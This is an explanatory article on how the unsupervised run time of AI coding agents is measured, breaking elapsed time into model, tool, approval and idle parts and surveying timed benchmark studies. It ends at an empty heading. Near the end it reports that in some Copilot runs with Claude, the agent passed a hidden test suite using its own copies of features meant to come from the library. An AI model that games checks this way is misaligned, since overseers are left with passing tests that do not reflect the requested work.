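# Elapsed time and active work in measuring how long AI agents run unsupervised

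## What it means to say an agent ran for an hour unsupervised

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can run commands on a computer, edit files or search the web, then use the result to choose its next action. The best-known agents are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from GitHub, which all write software. Researchers have not settled on a definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word now covers systems with different abilities. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, cites a short definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is adequate for coding agents.

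A person can give such an agent one instruction, and the agent may take hundreds of actions before it reports back. People therefore want to know how long they can leave it alone, and the usual answer is a length of time, such as "the agent ran for an hour unsupervised." That hour is the clock time between the agent starting and stopping. How the agent spends that time depends on how the loop works.

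### One task from start to finish

A model cannot run a command itself. It writes a request in text, known as a tool call, and ordinary software around it, known as the harness, runs the command. In an example from Simon Willison, the developer whose formula Anthropic cites, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model writes a call to a weather function. The harness finds the call in the text, executes it, and sends the result back to the model in a new prompt.

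*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product. The harness puts the person's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. The agent then stops and waits, whether the message reports finished work or contains a question for the person. A run can also end when the person interrupts or the agent hits a developer's preset limit on passes or spending.

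Developer documentation from Anthropic walks through a small job, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code. With invented timings added, it goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Model's time | Tools' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs the tests; three fail | 5 s | 20 s |
| 2 | It reads the code file and the test file | 5 s | under 1 s |
| 3 | It edits the code and reruns the tests; all pass | 20 s | 20 s |
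| 4 | It tells the person that the bug is fixed | 5 s | none |

Each row is one *step*, which is a single call to the model and any tool calls it produces. The four steps make up one *turn*, which runs from a human message until the agent hands control back or someone interrupts it. The turn's *elapsed time*, the wall-clock time from start to stop, is about 75 seconds, including the 40 seconds spent waiting for tests.

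Now suppose the developer goes to lunch for 40 minutes, then types a second request, which takes the agent three minutes. Both turns belong to one *session* because the second continues the same conversation. The session lasts a little over 44 minutes, but the agent works for about four of them. A claim about how many hours an agent ran therefore means little unless it is clear whether they were measured over a turn or a session.

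Sources use different terms for the same units. Anthropic's developer documentation calls each pass through the loop a "turn", so by its count the job above took four turns. Bolin and Anthropic's own usage study count the whole job as one turn. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, calls the whole job a "request" and each pass a "step".

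Anyone who times many turns also has to choose which timing to report. When N timings are sorted from shortest to longest, the value at quantile q is in position ⌈qN⌉ (q times N, rounded up). Lassiter and Bent give this formula for completion times. With 1,000 turns, the *median* (q = 0.5) is the 500th timing, and the *99.9th percentile* (q = 0.999) is the 999th, with only one timing above it.

If 990 of those turns took 75 seconds and the other ten took an hour each, the median and the 99th percentile would both be 75 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile would be an hour. The mean would be about 110 seconds, which matches none of the turns. Real timings are skewed in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 4.3 minutes per turn and a median of 38 seconds.

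### Why people count minutes

Run length is easy to record. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot's software always emits a signal when the agent's loop ends, and recommends that developers rely on that signal to tell when the agent is done. Claude Code and Codex by default keep a log of every session with a timestamp on each event, so subtracting one timestamp from another gives the duration.

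The subtraction also requires no judgment about what the agent was doing, whereas rating how independently it acted requires a person or a model to read the work. Anthropic had Claude score individual tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, and it treats the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. Durations also avoid most privacy problems. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of every message and tool result before releasing their data, but kept the timings intact. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records, jellyfishresearch openly takes a practical approach, sorting agents by turn duration and human involvement without proposing a definition of autonomy, and focusing mostly on the longest turns.

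Measuring an agent's run in hours is also appealing because it sounds as familiar as saying that a colleague worked through a morning without asking for help. Robotics researchers also commonly link time to autonomy, calling a machine autonomous if it can go without an operator "for a protracted period of time". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes this definition as its starting point.

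Elapsed time, the end time minus the start time, is also used to measure speed. Lassiter and Bent's survey calls it "decision turnaround time" and lists it among the metrics for how well an agent carries out a goal, with shorter times being better. If an agent's typical run goes from 20 minutes to 40, the agent counts as more independent under one convention and slower under the other, and the duration alone isn't enough to determine which reading is right.

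### What autonomy means

Most definitions of autonomy are based on the absence of human involvement. Anthropic's study says it uses the term informally, to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. At the low end, the agent does exactly what someone explicitly asked for, and at the high end, it chooses both its actions and its methods while people take little or no part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents at the low end as stopping for approval at frequent checkpoints. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard way to classify or measure the degrees in between.

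Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment, not of a model alone. Anthropic attributes it jointly to the model's behavior, the user's oversight and the product's design. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting, so the same model doing the same work can need approval for every command or for none.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision by developers about how far an agent should operate without its user. They illustrate this with five versions of an agent that has the same model, tools and request each time, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT. In the least autonomous version, the person plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. In the middle version, the agent draws up the plan, then consults the person about which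 literature to pursue and whether the references are reliable. In the most autonomous version, the person can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

Run time measures what happened, so it fits Anthropic's sense of the word better than the design sense. An agent designed to work without human help still finishes a one-line edit in seconds, and a log of such edits would make it look closely supervised.

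Even as a record of what happened, elapsed time depends heavily on things unrelated to an agent's independence. Suppose a second agent does the auth.ts job in the same four steps, with the same commands and the same edit, and nobody steps in on either run. Its model produces output 2.5 times more slowly, the difference Anthropic reports between two settings of Opus 4.6, and its machine takes four minutes per test run instead of 20 seconds. The turn now lasts about nine and a half minutes instead of 75 seconds, more than seven times as long.

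### Three questions behind one number

People use a figure in minutes to answer three different questions: how long the agent went without anyone intervening, how much it decided, and how hard the task was. An agent can score high on any one of these and low on the other two.

Elapsed time comes closest to measuring how long an agent ran without intervention, but such a run may still be supervised. A developer may watch for the whole hour, ready to stop the agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) autonomy scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, distinguishes systems that act unless a human steps in from systems that act with no human involvement. Elapsed time doesn't distinguish between the two when the hour is uninterrupted.

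People can also be involved during a turn. Zhu and colleagues measured delays around Codex's tool calls that running the tools did not explain, and they suspect that waiting for approval, sometimes from a person, contributes to the longest ones. Part of an "autonomous" run may therefore be time someone spent reading a permission prompt. The researchers also note that a message typed while the agent is working reaches the model with the next tool result. The resulting step counts as one started by a tool, so the count of steps started by users leaves out this kind of steering.

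How a run ends also affects what its length measures. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*, describes a mode for Codex, in testing that August, that would create its own follow-up tasks across sessions and keep working until someone explicitly puts it to sleep. The length of a run in such a mode would mostly reflect when a person decided to switch it off.

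An agent can run for a long time without deciding much. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "decision autonomy" for a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool. It counts as highly autonomous on their definition because it runs without supervision, but it has little scope to do anything except the next sum.

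Run time is even more misleading when an agent is stuck. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a "loop rate", which is one minus the number of distinct actions or states divided by the total number of actions. An agent that takes 100 actions, only ten of them distinct, has a loop rate of 0.9. If each action takes equally long, it runs for as long as an agent that does 100 different useful things. An important decision can also take almost no time, since deleting a database needs only one command.

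People probably confuse run time most often with task difficulty, because both are measured in hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that it predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing. "Time horizon is not the length of time AIs can work independently", METR (2026) writes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people, so a five-hour task may take an agent far less than five hours. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* nevertheless treats a five-hour figure of this kind as a measure of how long AI can work on its own.

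News coverage can lead to the same mistake. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Those hours refer to the length of the tasks, not how long the agents ran. A headline about four hours of autonomous work could describe an agent that finished a four-hour task in 40 minutes or one that spent four hours on a 40-minute task.

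## The parts that add up to elapsed time

In the auth.ts job, 40 of the 75 seconds went on waiting for tests. Longer runs contain more kinds of waiting, and a pair of timestamps lumps them all together. For a single agent that does one thing at a time, the elapsed time of a turn is a sum:

T = Σ (F + n/r + U) + A + R + I

The terms in brackets occur in every step, and Σ adds them up over all the steps. F is the wait for the model's first *token*, including any queueing before the model starts. (Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one.) The model writes n tokens in the step at r tokens per second, and U is the time its tool calls take. The other three terms are totals for the whole turn. A is time spent waiting for a person's approval, R is time lost to failed requests and retries, and I is any other idle time.

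Researchers who schedule agents on cloud servers use the first half of this formula. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, computes a model's time as F + n/r, then adds each tool's delay multiplied by the number of times the agent calls it. Ismayilov's simulated agents never wait for a person, retry or sit idle. That is reasonable for deciding how to allocate servers, but it omits much of the elapsed time a developer would measure.

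*Generation time* is the time the model spends reading its input and writing its output, roughly F + n/r. *Tool time* is U. *Idle time*, when neither the model nor a tool is working, is A + I. *Active time* is elapsed time minus idle time, though some companies' meters don't count tool time as active.

### What sets each part

A request to a commercial model may have to queue on the provider's servers, so F rises when demand is high. The model then has to read its input before it writes anything. That input grows throughout a run because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request. A cache saves the servers from redoing most of this reading, but for customers with an API key it expires after five minutes by default, and the first request after a longer break reprocesses everything. A slow test suite can therefore lengthen the model's part of the next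 step as well as the tool's part of the current one.

An outside observer cannot separate the time a request spends in the queue from the time the model spends reading it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, measures from when the client issues the request to when the first piece of the response arrives, so its figure combines network, queueing and reading time.

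Writing speed depends on the model's size, the hardware and how many other requests share it. The number of tokens depends on the model and its settings. Many models write out long reasoning before they act, and Anthropic notes that the default limit on this reasoning can be tens of thousands of tokens per request. At 50 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take six minutes and 40 seconds.

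Tool time depends on what the tool does and where it runs. How long a test suite takes depends on the number of tests and the speed of the machine, while a web search also depends on someone else's servers. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's median tool call took 1.19 seconds on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds.

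A computer can also be mostly idle during a long run. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), average processor use was 86% for agents that searched a local document collection, 22% for coding agents and 14% for agents that searched the web. The machines running the web-search agents mostly waited for replies from other computers.

Approval waits depend on where the person is and what else they are doing. They are also hard to isolate, because if a log records only when each tool call started and when its result came back, the measured tool time includes the wait. Zhu and colleagues found that 18.6% of Codex's tool time was delay they could not attribute to running the tools. Approval waits may account for some of that delay, but so may scheduling and starting a command shell.

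If a server is overloaded or a request times out, the harness retries the request. An agent can also be idle for reasons other than waiting for approval, such as sleeping until a scheduled check. Logs can also count this idle time as tool time. For example, if an agent runs a command that pauses for ten minutes, the log shows a ten-minute tool call.

### A run of 44 and a half minutes

Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to do a bigger job than the auth.ts one (all figures here are invented). In each step, the model takes two seconds to produce its first token, then writes 400 tokens at 50 per second. The agent makes one tool call per step, except for one step with two calls and the last step with none, for a total of 60. Two of those calls run a slow test suite. At one point the agent asks for permission, and the developer takes nine minutes to answer.

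| Part | Calculation | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for first tokens | 60 × 2 s | 120 | 4.5% |
| Writing tokens | 60 × 400 ÷ 50 | 480 | 18.0% |
| Quick tool calls | 58 × 0.5 s | 29 | 1.1% |
| Test runs | 2 × 12 min | 1,440 | 54.0% |
| Approval wait | 1 × 9 min | 540 | 20.2% |
| Retries | | 60 | 2.2% |
| **Total** | | **2,669** | **100%** |

The total is 44.5 minutes. Generation takes ten of them, and the test suite takes 24.

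Now change the circumstances and leave the agent's work alone:

| Change | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 min |
| The model writes 2.5 times faster | 39.7 min |
| Each test run takes 2 minutes instead of 12 | 24.5 min |
| Both, and no approval wait | 10.7 min |

In all four versions the agent takes the same 60 steps, writes the same 24,000 tokens and makes the same edits, but the first version lasts more than four times as long as the last. On a chart that measured agent autonomy by run length, the run with the slow tests and the absent developer would rank highest.

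The example holds the steps fixed, but delays in real runs can change them. Each of the three long pauses would outlast a five-minute cache, so the next step would probably start more slowly than the table assumes. People may also interrupt a slow run, which would make the turn shorter. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause and attributed 17% of them to Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive".

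### Why a faster model shortens the run so little

The factor of 2.5 comes from Fast Mode, a paid setting that Anthropic launched for its model Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026 and later extended to Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, put the launch price at six times the normal rate, before a temporary discount. Fast Mode runs the same model in a different serving configuration, and Anthropic promises identical quality at up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist* specifies that the gain is in output token speed, so the example keeps the two-second wait for the first token.

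So a customer can pay six times as much per token for a model that writes 2.5 times faster and get the job back 11% sooner. The reason is that writing tokens took only 18% of the time to begin with. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a share p of the total and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

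If the model's writing takes up 18% of the elapsed time (p = 0.18) and becomes 2.5 times faster (s = 2.5), the whole run speeds up by a factor of 1.12. Even if the model wrote instantly, the factor would be 1.22 and the run would still last 36.5 minutes. The test runs take up 54% of the elapsed time, so making them six times faster speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1.82.

Speeding up one part of a run increases the other parts' share of elapsed time. In the example, once the tests take two minutes each, writing tokens makes up a third of the shorter run, and the same Fast Mode speeds up the run by a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.12. When only the model speeds up, the share of tool time rises from 55% to 62%. Bai and colleagues expect tools to take a growing share of agents' time as models get faster. If that holds in practice, run lengths will depend increasingly on the speed of test suites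 and web servers.

Changes in model speed complicate any comparison of run lengths over time. Anthropic's usage study lists faster models among the reasons that turn duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. A run that is mostly writing will shrink a lot, while one that is mostly testing will barely change.

Two details of Fast Mode make its effect harder to trace in logs. When a user hits its rate limit, Claude Code switches to standard speed until a cooldown ends, so a single long run can contain both speeds. Anthropic also recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where nobody is waiting for the output. If developers follow that advice, the longest recorded runs are disproportionately ones at standard speed.

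Claude Code also has a separate effort level setting. Lowering it speeds up responses by making the model think less, which reduces n, but Anthropic warns that quality may suffer on complex tasks. Unlike Fast Mode, a lower effort level can change what the agent decides.

### When work overlaps

The parts add up to elapsed time only if the agent does one thing at a time. If a harness runs several tool calls from one step in parallel, the step lasts as long as the slowest call. If the two 12-minute test runs covered unrelated parts of the program and ran in parallel, the example would last 32.5 minutes instead of 44.5 for the same work.

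Agents can also start other agents, called subagents. Five subagents that work side by side for ten minutes each add ten minutes to the elapsed time, although they do 50 minutes of work in total. *DynAMO* (2026) describes such a system for managing industrial equipment and reports measurements in which the time saved comes from overlapping the agents' reasoning, while each agent reasons as much as before. Anthropic lists subagents among the factors that tend to make turns shorter, so run-length figures could fall even when a team of agents is doing more work.

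When parts of a job overlap, elapsed time is calculated from the longest chain of work in which each piece has to wait for the one before. Ismayilov draws a job as a graph in which an agent cannot start until the agents it depends on have finished. Given enough machines, the elapsed time is the length of the slowest path through that graph, and speeding up work off that path does not shorten it.

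Much of what agents do resists overlapping, because the result of one tool call determines what the model writes next. By Bai and colleagues' estimate, only 15% to 25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could have run alongside the call before. Their system, Spork, gets round this by guessing:

1. The model starts reasoning about its next action as usual. After its first token, the software starts a second copy and forces that copy to write a tool call straight away.
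2. If the copy assigns its guess a high enough probability, the software runs the guessed tool while the original is still reasoning.
3. When the original reaches its own tool call, the software compares the two. If they match, it uses the result it already has. If they don't, it throws that result away and runs the right call in the ordinary way.

Bai and colleagues tried this with the model Qwen3-32B on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches. The median time per question fell from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the 95th percentile fell 18%, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary version's.

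Amdahl's law also limits the speedup from running tools while the model reasons. If tools take up a share f of the time and the software could overlap all of it with the model's reasoning, the run would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). On BrowseComp, where Bai and colleagues measured a share of 36.6%, that factor is 1.58.

When generation and tool calls overlap, their logged times can sum to more than the elapsed time, and subtracting one from the elapsed time no longer gives the other.

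### How much of the generation time is deciding

The ten minutes of generation are an upper limit on the time the agent spent making decisions, since it decides nothing while a test suite runs. But a lot of generation has little to do with deciding. Two of the ten minutes are waits for a first token, and much of the rest may be boilerplate, the standard code that every program of a certain kind needs. At 50 tokens per second, a 2,000-token file of set-up code takes 40 seconds to write, while a 20-token sentence in which the agent chooses to replace a project's database takes less than half a second, even though the consequences may last for years.

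Spork gives some evidence on when a model chooses its next action. Across five benchmarks, the forced copy named the right tool between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time after seeing almost none of the reasoning. In one case, it produced the exact web search that the original produced about 2,000 tokens later. Taken alone, this suggests that long stretches of reasoning come after the choice and do not affect it.

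The arguments of the tool calls, meaning the inputs the model gives the tool, such as search terms, suggest the opposite. On GAIA, the copy got the arguments exactly right only 7.6% of the time at the start, 61% when it could see four-fifths of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end. For an agent with a handful of tools, searching the web is often the only sensible next move, so guessing it proves little. Choosing what to search for is harder, and the model seems to have worked that out as it went along. So some of the generation time is deliberation, though the logs don't show which part.

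Generation time also depends on how fast the model runs. In the example, Fast Mode cuts it from 600 seconds to 312 without changing any decisions. Counting tokens would avoid this problem, since the agent writes 24,000 at either speed, but it would still give the boilerplate file a hundred times the weight of the sentence about the database.

### The clocks that products already keep

Software companies have long had to separate these parts to find out why their products are slow and to decide what to charge for. Claude Code can record nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a documentation page for administrators, its tracing feature times the whole turn, each model request with its retries, the wait for the first token, each wait for permission and each tool's execution. It also labels failed requests with the cause, such as server overload. The feature is in beta and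 off by default, so most users never collect these figures.

Tracing records a subagent's model requests under the tool call that started the subagent, so anyone who adds up only the top-level entries will count all of the subagent's reasoning time as tool time.

Ordinary users of Claude Code can see two durations for a session. One is the total time the session has been running. The other, as Anthropic defines it, is the time spent waiting for responses from the API, the interface through which Claude Code reaches the model. A sample readout in *How to Track Claude Code Usage, Costs, and Token Limits*, a third-party guide, shows six hours and 33 minutes of session time and six minutes and 20 seconds of API time, which is 1.6% of the session. Someone could cite an official figure to describe that session as either a six-hour run or a six-minute one.

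In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the API duration includes the work of background subagents, so it could exceed elapsed time when several run at once.

Claude Code also has a counter for active time, which Anthropic describes as time spent actively using the product, excluding idle time. One part of it covers the person typing and reading responses. The other covers the agent, and includes both the model's responses and the execution of tools. If the developer in the example was away from the keyboard during the nine-minute wait, Claude Code's clocks would give roughly these readings for the same run:

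| Clock | What it includes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Everything from the prompt to the stop | 44.5 min |
| Active time, agent's part | Model responses and running tools | about 35 min |
| API duration | Waiting for model responses | 10 to 11 min |
| Permission wait | Waiting for the developer | 9 min |

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, bills large customers in Agent Compute Units, which depend mainly on the number and complexity of the actions Devin takes. Cognition says that Devin uses no units while it waits for the user, waits for a test suite or sets up a code repository, apart from the few needed to keep its virtual machine running. On those terms, 33 of the 44.5 minutes in the example would cost very little. Devin also goes to sleep after five minutes of inactivity by default, so it would have been asleep for part of the approval wait.

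A 24-minute stretch of testing thus counts as active time in Anthropic's telemetry but is close to free on a Devin bill. Both choices make sense, because an administrator wants to know how long the tool was in use, while a company selling an agent's labour has trouble justifying a charge for time the agent spends waiting. But the two companies' "active hours" would not be comparable, even for identical runs.

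Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud services has one charge for active work and another for being switched on, even when it is idle. Stopping the agent ends the first charge, but the second continues until the customer deletes the agent.

OpenTelemetry is trying to give all such products a common vocabulary. Its basic unit is the span, a named piece of work with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for running an agent, querying a model and executing a tool, which would let an analyst compute generation time and tool time the same way for any product that complied. The conventions list no operation for waiting on a person, so the analyst would have to infer approval waits from the gaps between spans.

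The conventions have since moved to their own repository, where they still have the status "Development", according to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure. Products follow them only partly. Honeycomb, which makes software for analysing such records, tells its customers that Claude Code's spans keep their own names and need translating first.

Until a standard is widely adopted, the total can leave out a part that nobody thought to time. The first measurements in *DynAMO* recorded zero tool time because the researchers had not attached a timer to the tools. They reran the experiment with artificial delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, and the tools' share rose to 9%.

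## What timed benchmark runs show

A benchmark gives an agent set tasks and scores the results. Timing the runs gives cleaner measurements than timing ordinary use, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a user to approve commands or return from a break. A run is normally a single turn. Researchers can also repeat a task with one thing changed, such as the model or the time allowed, and measure how the run's length changes.

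Because researchers choose the tasks, hardware and instructions, timed benchmark runs don't show how long developers leave agents alone or how often they step in. The split of time between model and tools may not carry over to real use either. In developers' own logs, Zhu and colleagues found that tools took 59.8% of the response time, while benchmark studies have reported figures from 2% to 73%.

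### How the time divides

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code on 144 runs of software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. Of these, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor (GPU), and the other 33 repeated some of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cloud. The average run took 10.8 minutes with GLM and 5.8 minutes with Haiku, including the start-up time needed to prepare a container (the sealed-off environment in which the agent works) and launch the agent. Tools took between 0% and 86% of a run's active time, which here means everything after start-up.

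Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, also used Claude Code, but with two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on a server with two GPUs. They ran each model with and without reasoning on five benchmarks covering data analysis, general research, software engineering and command-line work. Two of the benchmarks were too expensive to run in full, so they sampled 100 tasks from each. They timed model requests and tool calls.

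Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. For each task, the agent had access to a published specialist model and had to work out how to run it. They tried 432 combinations of settings five times on each task, for 8,640 runs with three sizes of the model Qwen3.5. They stopped each run after 5, 10 or 20 minutes. They then made another 4,800 runs with Step-3.7-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

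Bai and colleagues measured how long agents wait for tools on three benchmarks. Their BrowseComp measurements cover 240 questions and 1,487 steps.

| Study | Work | Model | Tools | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering | 40–45% | 13–24% | 31–48% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five mixed benchmarks | 71–98% | 2–29% | Not counted |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Running scientific models | 27–46% | 54–73% | Not counted |
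| Bai and colleagues | Database look-ups (tau2-bench) | The rest | 16% | Not counted |
| | Web questions (GAIA) | The rest | 19% | Not counted |
| | Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | The rest | 37% | Not counted |

### Why the shares disagree

Start-up time accounts for part of the disagreement. Without it, the average tool share in Zheng and colleagues' runs rises to 20% with Haiku and 35% with GLM. Most of the start-up time was spent preparing the container's files, which took up between 2.9 and 17.3 gigabytes. The researchers had already excluded download time. A developer who opens Claude Code in a project on their own laptop has no container to prepare.

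The type of work makes a bigger difference. Wiedmann and colleagues' agents had to load specialist models, run them over hundreds of DNA or RNA sequences and, in one task, train a model further, so their tool calls did a lot of computing. At the other extreme, Yuan and colleagues' agents answered DABStep's data questions largely with text searches and short scripts, and the language model took 96–98% of the time.

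Long coding jobs vary just as much. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 212 published runs of Claude and Codex on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of coding sessions that can last hours. The average run spent 9,315 seconds, or more than two and a half hours, in tool calls. It made 266 calls, 31 of which lasted at least 30 seconds. Tasks that involved cloning an existing application had almost no calls that long, while refactoring and model-training tasks had between 22 and 75.

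A few slow calls can also make up most of the total waiting time in web searches. On BrowseComp, the tool took less than two seconds in 83% of steps and the median wait was 1.19 seconds, but waits of 70 seconds or more raised the mean to 8.92 seconds.

Bai and colleagues' 16% tool share for tau2-bench depends on a delay they chose. The benchmark's tools return prepared answers, so the researchers added two seconds per call to imitate a real database. If two seconds is 16% of an average step, the rest of the step takes 10.5 seconds. A half-second delay would have produced a tool share of about 5%, and a five-second delay about 32%. The GAIA and BrowseComp figures come from real web tools.

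The speed of the system serving the model also matters. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Yuan and colleagues' server generated about 30 tokens per second for each request with 15 agents running at once, but about 10 with 25 agents. With 25, the server ran out of memory for the agents' cached conversations and had to keep reprocessing them, which slowed output for every agent. Tools took at most 17.6% of the time on this benchmark. That share would fall to about 7% if generation took three times as long and tool time stayed the same.

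*QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that studies quantum materials by running simulations. With a Qwen model on local GPUs, generation took 61% of the time and simulation 38%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in the cloud, the same task took a third as long, with 29% of the time spent on generation and 70% on simulation. Simulation's share nearly doubled even though the agent spent less time on it. For example, if the Qwen run took 90 minutes, generation would take about 55 minutes and simulation 34, compared with about 9 and 21 minutes in a 30-minute Luna run.

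The tool time reported in these studies includes some model time. Yuan and colleagues count everything a subagent does, including its reasoning, as part of the tool call that started it. On GAIA, these calls averaged 916 seconds with Qwen in reasoning mode, so the true tool share there is probably lower than the reported maximum of 29%. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, subagents made up 17% of Haiku's tool time.

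The studies differ in too many ways for an average to be meaningful. The tool share depends on the agent, the work it is doing and the system it runs on, so no single figure is typical of agents in general.

### Speed and progress

Wiedmann and colleagues' measurements, which are medians over all runs of each model, show how loosely writing speed is tied to the number of steps per minute:

| Model | Generation per step | Steps per minute | Tokens per second | Model share | Tool share |
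|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.4 s | 7.2 | 127 | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.1 s | 6.0 | 83 | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5 s | 6.1 | 70 | 45% | 55% |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 4.3 s | 6.0 | 94 | 46% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.6 s | 3.6 | 84 | 27% | 73% |

The smallest Qwen model generates text 1.8 times as fast as the largest but takes only 18% more steps per minute. Sonnet 5 generates text faster than the largest Qwen but takes far fewer steps per minute. Dividing the medians suggests that tools ran for about 12 seconds per step with Sonnet and about five with Qwen.

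On the three tasks where the specialist model was worth using, Sonnet took fewer steps per minute than the largest Qwen but finished sooner on average. Sonnet's runs averaged 13.5 steps and 244 seconds, while Qwen's averaged 24.7 steps and 342 seconds. Qwen's scores were slightly higher, though.

### What makes a run longer

Some of the variation is chance. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with nothing changed, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent edited different code each time. Any single timing could easily have been almost twice or almost half as long.

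Failure can also lengthen a run. On ADE-Bench, a set of data analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma averaged 18 steps with reasoning and 109 without. The longest run without reasoning had 786 steps because the model kept trying to edit a file and getting an error. Without reasoning, 95% of Gemma's 2,757 attempts to edit files failed.

Vague instructions can also make a run longer. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told the agent, from the task alone to full instructions for running the right specialist model. Agents with less information ran longer, cost more and scored lower. A person who writes a detailed request may therefore get a shorter run and a better result.

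The tools an agent has for checking its work may matter even more. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot to rebuild a library of components for displaying tables on web pages in a different programming framework. They ran it nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a third of the runs, the agent had no checking tool. In the rest, it could run a set of 222 tests at any time and see which ones passed, but not how they worked. Copilot could run any command without approval, and no run hit a time limit, so each one lasted until the agent decided it was done.

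| Claude's runs | Without the checking tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 | 6 |
| Duration | about 17–27 min | 65–221 min |
| Steps | 92–177 | 212–968 |
| Uses of the tool | 0 | 35–114 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 165–189 | 222 |

The shortest run with the tool lasted more than twice as long as the longest run without it. Running tests took some of the extra time. One full check took 52 seconds, and at that rate 35 to 114 checks would add 30 to 99 minutes. This estimate is rough because an agent may run only some of the tests, and failing tests may take longer than passing ones.

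The agent also had more to do once it knew what was broken. Without the tool, Claude wrote its own simple tests and stopped with 33 to 57 of the 222 behaviours still missing or wrong. In one of these runs, it decided against a more thorough test in a web browser because "the unit tests cover the logic". With the tool, it got a list of failures after each check and kept going until there were none.

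The tool made no difference if the agent didn't use it. In one run, GPT-5.5 looked at the tool's help page but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes and 22 steps, and its library passed 161 tests.

The design does not fully isolate the effect of the checking tool, because agents that had it also received a set of demonstration pages from the original library and had to build a demonstration of their own to run the tests. Each group also had only three to six runs. But Wiedmann and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction across thousands of runs. They gave two models a tool that scored the agent's current answer on request. On the three tasks where the specialist helped, average run time rose from 346 to 453 seconds with Qwen3.5-122B and from 369 to 455 seconds with Step-3.7-Flash. Their runs were limited to 20 minutes, which left less room for run time to increase.

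Nobody intervened in any of Ma and colleagues' runs, but Copilot's lasted several times longer when it had a test suite. That doesn't mean it became several times more autonomous. It arguably gained some autonomy, since feedback let it correct mistakes that a person would otherwise have had to point out. But the longer runs didn't always deliver what the researchers had asked for. In two of Claude's six runs with the test suite, the demonstration passed all 222 tests using its own copies of features that should have come from the library.

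### What a time limit does to the comparison

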